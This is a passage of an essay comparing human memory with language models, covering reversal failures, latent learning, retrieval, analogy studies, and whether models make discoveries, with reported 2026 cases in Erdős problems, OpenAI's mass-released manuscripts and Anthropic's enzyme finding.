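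The same remedy does not work for models. In the reversal dataset, each invented entity was the subject of 20 facts, and the model trained on the reverse of nearly all of them. It had plenty of practice producing an entity's name as an answer, yet it could not produce that name for the one missing reversal. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a real difference between people and next-token models. However, the students learned word pairs while the model learned statements about fierceness, and the students knew they might be tested in either direction, so they could have practised both.

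The pattern in people also fits the division between two memory systems. McClelland and colleagues describe learning arbitrary word pairs as a typical hippocampus-dependent task, and people recall such pairs equally well in both directions. Links between long-familiar words, which presumably depend more on the neocortex, seem to be directional. If that holds up, human memory is most like a model's weights where the hippocampus is least involved. But none of these studies was designed to test this, and the asymmetry in recalling lists minutes after learning them fits less well.

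### People also fail to use what they know

Alfred North Whitehead complained in *The Aims of Education* (1929) about "inert ideas", which students take in without using, testing or combining them. Psychologists later produced the problem in the laboratory. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them along separate roads. They then gave the same people a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

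Without a hint, most people failed to apply the story to the puzzle. Many more solved it once the experimenters suggested that the story might help. These people had a working episodic memory and had read the story recently, but did not connect it to the tumour when they needed it.

The hint did part of what oracle retrieval does for a model, since it pointed people to the story but did not repeat it. In experiments in 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that more people solved the puzzle without a hint if they had first compared two stories with the same kind of solution. Variety seems to help people, as it helped models that read the same fact in several forms.

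Missing an analogy is more excusable than failing the codebook test. A story about a fortress shares no names or objects with a puzzle about a tumour, so nothing obvious brings the story to mind, whereas the codebook test starts with the codebook's name. A person who could recite the codebook could presumably also use it to encode a message, perhaps slowly, even if some entries had never come up before.

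Patricia Bauer's studies of what she calls self-derivation are closer to tests of whether models can combine facts from different documents. A child might hear in one story that dolphins live in groups called pods, and in another that they communicate by clicking and squeaking. The child then has to say how a pod communicates. Children sometimes work out the answer without help, older children more often than younger ones, but even adults don't always combine such facts.

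Those failures show that integration isn't automatic in people, but the tests differ too much to show that people and models are equally bad at it. A child has heard each fact only a few times, while the models in the two-hop experiments trained on many wordings of each fact. The child can also pause and think of dolphins before answering, whereas the models did worst when they had to answer immediately.

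### Clues that give the answer away

When a test uses ordinary language, models can often answer correctly without making the inference it is meant to test. Lampinen and colleagues studied this with a dataset about 1,100 entities in a hierarchy of categories. They used it to test reversals, two-step inferences and facts about a category for which the training data gave only the parent category, each with 64 possible answers. In one version, models could use associations to find the answer. For instance, a model that has never read that eagles have wings may still connect eagles with other birds and birds with wings.

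When associations were strong, even models without retrieval did fairly well on tests such as reversal. The researchers then took the wrong answers from the same part of the hierarchy as the right one, so that associations helped less. All the models did worse, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer, though it was still smaller than in the codebook and reversal tests. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because the documents contained few examples that taught models to use their context.

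Ordinary text is full of such associations, which limits how far the near-zero scores apply to commercial models. Lampinen and colleagues use the same explanation for the Pangolin chatbot, whose model connected facts from separate documents and answered in German. They suggest that a chain of associations could have led from the chatbot to German without latent learning.

That reply weakens the argument somewhat, because counting every success as association makes the claim that models don't learn latently hard to refute. It would also be fair to apply the same standard to animals. A thirsty rat that runs to the water may be following a simple but useful association between that part of the maze and water.

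### Finding the right memory

Oracle retrieval skips the step of remembering where people in the tumour experiment failed. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they avoid this problem, and that human memory doesn't always produce the relevant experience when it's needed. Their experiments therefore show what a model could do with a perfect memory search, but don't test a realistic one.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested a model that had to find its own memories. They stored the model's internal state at each position in a collection of training text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system looked for stored states similar to the current one and mixed their continuations with the model's own prediction:

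p = 0.25 × p from retrieved examples + 0.75 × p from the model

In the test, a model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For sentences with relative clauses, GPT-2 XL got 89% right when the words were common but only 41% when they were rare. With 16 retrieved examples, these scores rose to 95% and 70%, so the gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 25. A smaller model, trained on 50 million words of speech to children, improved similarly. Retrieving examples by meaning alone mostly didn't help, because the useful examples were those with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence.

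This shows that memory can help without an oracle, but it doesn't test latent learning. Next-token prediction requires grammar, and the retrieved examples only reinforce a prediction that the model could make anyway. The system also never puts the old text back into the prompt, where the model could reread it. The same method would probably help little with "Who taught Aristotle?", since the stored state that leads to "Aristotle" comes from a sentence about whom Plato taught.

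The result about structure suggests why retrieval is hard. A search for text similar to a complaint against Meta could easily return other complaints instead of Anya's biography.

### Thinking, rewriting and tools

The codebook model had the two abilities it needed: it could recite a definition when given the codebook's name, and encode a message when given the definition. If the test had let it recite the definition before encoding the message, it would probably have succeeded without episodic memory. But the test required it to encode the message immediately, much as the direct comparisons of people's majors required an immediate answer.

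Today's models can usually think before they answer, so the codebook result applies less to them than it seems to. Thinking is less certain to help with reversal, because the model would first have to come up with Plato. Thinking would help the maze agent only if the agent could reproduce a route it had never needed, which the experiment did not test.

Training can also remove some of the failures, as it did for reversal in models that learned to restore hidden words. Developers can add text to the training data that spells out reversals and other conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such additions work and that people probably use several strategies, but they object that someone has to guess in advance which conclusions will matter. Storing experiences avoids that guess, but the relevant experience has to be found later.

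A system that can search its earlier conversations or its training documents has a rough equivalent of episodic memory. People draw on all of their memory, so in one way it is fairer to compare them with such a system than with a model that works only from its weights. However, search also gives the system an advantage, because it can return text word for word, which people can rarely do.

### Differences of kind and of degree

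People can store a single experience quickly, and in this they differ in kind from a model that works only from its weights. The students in Kahana's experiment recalled about a third of the word pairs after seeing them once for two seconds, and about 73% after seeing them five times. The model in the biography experiment was trained on each text 540 times and still could not answer questions about it. Comparing these results overstates the contrast, because the students had only 12 pairs to learn and were tested soon afterwards, while the model had 100,000 people to learn about. Still, an ordinary prompt does not change a model's weights at all. Adding a searchable record of past text removes much of this difference, so it is specific to one design rather than true of AI in general.

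Models' one-way storage of facts is also a difference in kind, at least from how people learn pairs of unrelated words, but it depends on how the models are trained.

Models and people both sometimes fail to use a fact they have stored, so the difference here looks more like one of degree. Much like models, people miss useful analogies and fail to combine facts they know, and they improve with hints and varied examples. Models can fail even when the task names the information they need. People seem to do this less often, but nobody has measured both on the same task.

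No one has tested how much of the remaining gap comes from memory and how much from the chance to think. Researchers could teach people a few short codebooks until they can recite them, let them practise with only some of the entries, and then ask them to encode messages that use the others. Half the people would have to answer almost instantly, and the rest could take their time. Researchers would give a model the same test with and without thinking. If people also fail on the unpractised entries when they have no time, their advantage in this task would come mainly from the ability to recall the definition and then work through it. If they succeed even under time pressure, they would have learned the entries in a form that training did not produce in the models' weights.

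## The argument from missing discoveries

Language models can recite far more facts than any one person, yet people have made most scientific discoveries. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, asked a scientist why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes his question in full. He suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

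As an argument, this has four premises:

1. Models store the relevant facts.
2. Some of these facts together imply something new and valuable.
3. A person who knew all of them would notice.
4. Models do not notice.

If all four premises are true, models lack something that helps people turn knowledge into discoveries. The first premise is more likely to be true of facts on Wikipedia than of a result in one obscure paper, because the best models seem to have encoded nearly all the facts on Wikipedia.

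### Undiscovered public knowledge

The information scientist Don Swanson gave a famous example of the second premise in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Swanson found papers reporting that patients often had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. He also found papers from another field reporting that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no one who had proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. He called such unconnected findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

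In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil helped patients tolerate cold, but only those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. Swanson had formed a good hypothesis by reading, but testing it took an experiment. A model that had read every medical paper could also form the hypothesis, but it could not confirm it by reading alone.

Ordinary training does little to connect the two sets of papers in a model. But a model that writes out its reasoning about treatments for Raynaud's could note that patients have thick blood, and those words could then cue what it has stored about fish oil. Failures on two-hop questions therefore don't explain missing discoveries well if the model can write out its reasoning. A bigger obstacle is that someone first has to ask about Raynaud's, or the model has to pick it out from thousands of other subjects.

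### Would a person notice?

The third premise is hard to test directly because nobody has read as much text as a language model is trained on, but history gives some reason to doubt it. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed that nature does something similar. Many people knew the relevant facts and did not make the connection. The fish oil case is weaker evidence against the premise, because a specialist in Raynaud's might never have read a paper about fish oil. People also miss analogies with stories they have just read.

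Patel could reply that Darwin, Wallace and Swanson did eventually notice, and that models have far more facts to connect. A fair comparison would have to account for how much time people and models spend looking for connections, and models spend most of their computation on tasks that users give them. *Dwarkesh's Question* recalls its author's 2023 reply that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", though the author was less sure by 2025.

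The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks models lack scaffolding, a surrounding program that feeds them useful data and acts on what they write. On this view, the same model might make discoveries if a program directed it to search for them.

### The cost of searching for connections

*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 proposal by Gwern, describes one design for such a program, based on how people sometimes have ideas when their minds wander. The program repeatedly draws two concepts from memory. One model explores possible links between them, and another, the critic, judges whether any link is valuable. The program adds the good ideas to its memory, where they can become part of later pairs. Gwern argues that pairs may be enough, because the program can reach an idea that combines three facts in two steps, as long as the critic rates one of the pairs interesting enough to keep.

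This saves a great deal of work. With n concepts, the number of pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

so 10,000 concepts give about 50 million pairs, compared with about 167 billion groups of three. Even the pairs would be a problem for the critic. Suppose 50 of them contain a real discovery, and the critic recognises all 50 but also wrongly approves 1% of the rest. It would then approve about 500,000 pairs, and only one in 10,000 of these would be worth pursuing.

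Gwern calls the cost of this search a "daydreaming tax" and roughly estimates that it could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. Few users would pay that for an occasional new idea. The proposal plausibly explains why models might make few discoveries even without a defect in how they store or combine facts, but it does not show that this is the actual reason.

We should also expect discoveries to come first in fields where results are easier to check. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while a proposed treatment needs a trial. Most of the evidence from 2026 does come from mathematics.

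### Open problems with checkable answers

Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who lists a problem as open if he doesn't know a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that he had missed.

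Bloom later helped the research organisation Epoch AI build a stricter test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

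Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table shows the five problems it solved at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
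| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two selections of numbers have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

All 172 attempts at the other problems failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those successes did not depend on a lucky search. Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. For an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

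Astra could not have memorised these solutions, because nobody had published one before its training data ended. But the mathematics it combined may not all have come from its weights. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Repeating the successful attempts without these papers would show whether stored knowledge was enough. People supplied the problems and their exact statements, and Astra worked alone for 15 or 16 hours on each of the two problems it solved in the official test.

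### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has claimed far more results from its own tests. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Results that use other people's ideas are still relevant to Patel's question, since he asked why models don't connect what others have found. But the missing citations make it harder to tell how much of the connection the earlier papers had already made.

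On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the published results correspond to about 9% of them. The 9% is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

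The searches behind the published results seem to have been fairly short. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. That average doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI also says almost every result came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But the company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

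Mathematicians have only begun to verify the release. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, so a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. The release does have some outside support, since by October 29 Epoch AI counted 17 of its 68 Erdős problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

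OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, shows why it matters whether a written proof matches its Lean version. A study led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two proofs did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

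The source of the ideas is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A Lean check can't settle the dispute because it only tests whether a proof is correct.

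On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof related to another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it, so the claim adds little evidence for now.

### Claude and the enzyme system

A case from biology is closer to the kind of noticing Patel described. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA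 in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was beside a gene for a known enzyme and another for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that researchers had already identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise key features of the system around it, which the company calls ART. Nobody yet knows what ART does.

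Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was the first to find these enzymes. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*, says that he found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules over a year ago. The group had analysed the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. Mestre had also uploaded to Claude drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replies that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

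According to Anthropic, Claude found the repeats in data that the agents were reading and used its stored knowledge of biology to recognise that they were unusual. If Claude had instead learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, the discovery would be partly recall. Anthropic could let an independent auditor search the training data for those drafts. If they weren't there, Claude could not have learned about the system from them in training. If they were, the auditor would still have to find out whether they affected the result.

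### What the argument still supports

Models can now discover new things, at least in mathematics. Astra's verified solutions to Erdős problems are enough to refute the claim that they can't, even if many of OpenAI's other results turn out to be wrong. Models can combine existing mathematics into new results when someone gives them a precise question and enough time.

A narrower version of Patel's argument still holds, because none of these cases shows a model noticing, without someone setting it a research task, that facts from its training imply something valuable. In the mathematical cases, someone had already found a question worth answering, and a computer could check a formal answer. Patel's imagined reader of medical facts would have to find both the question and the answer. The enzyme search left more for the model to notice, but people still chose the research programme, and the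 crucial DNA sequences were in the data the agents searched.

This narrower version is weaker evidence about what models lack. A model normally runs only when someone gives it a task, so the absence of unprompted discoveries may reflect how people use models as well as what models can do. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat Swanson's work with connections that a model cannot have read about. They would train a model on medical papers published up to a certain date, then choose pairs of findings that someone connected only later, along with similar pairs that produced no discovery.

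The researchers could test the model with both findings in the prompt, then with only a question about the disease, then with an instruction to search all of medicine for promising connections. If the model succeeded only with the findings in the prompt, it would have trouble recalling or using what it had stored. If it also succeeded when asked about the disease but failed in the open search, its main difficulty would be choosing where to look. Giving medical researchers the same open search and the same papers would test whether people would notice the connection.
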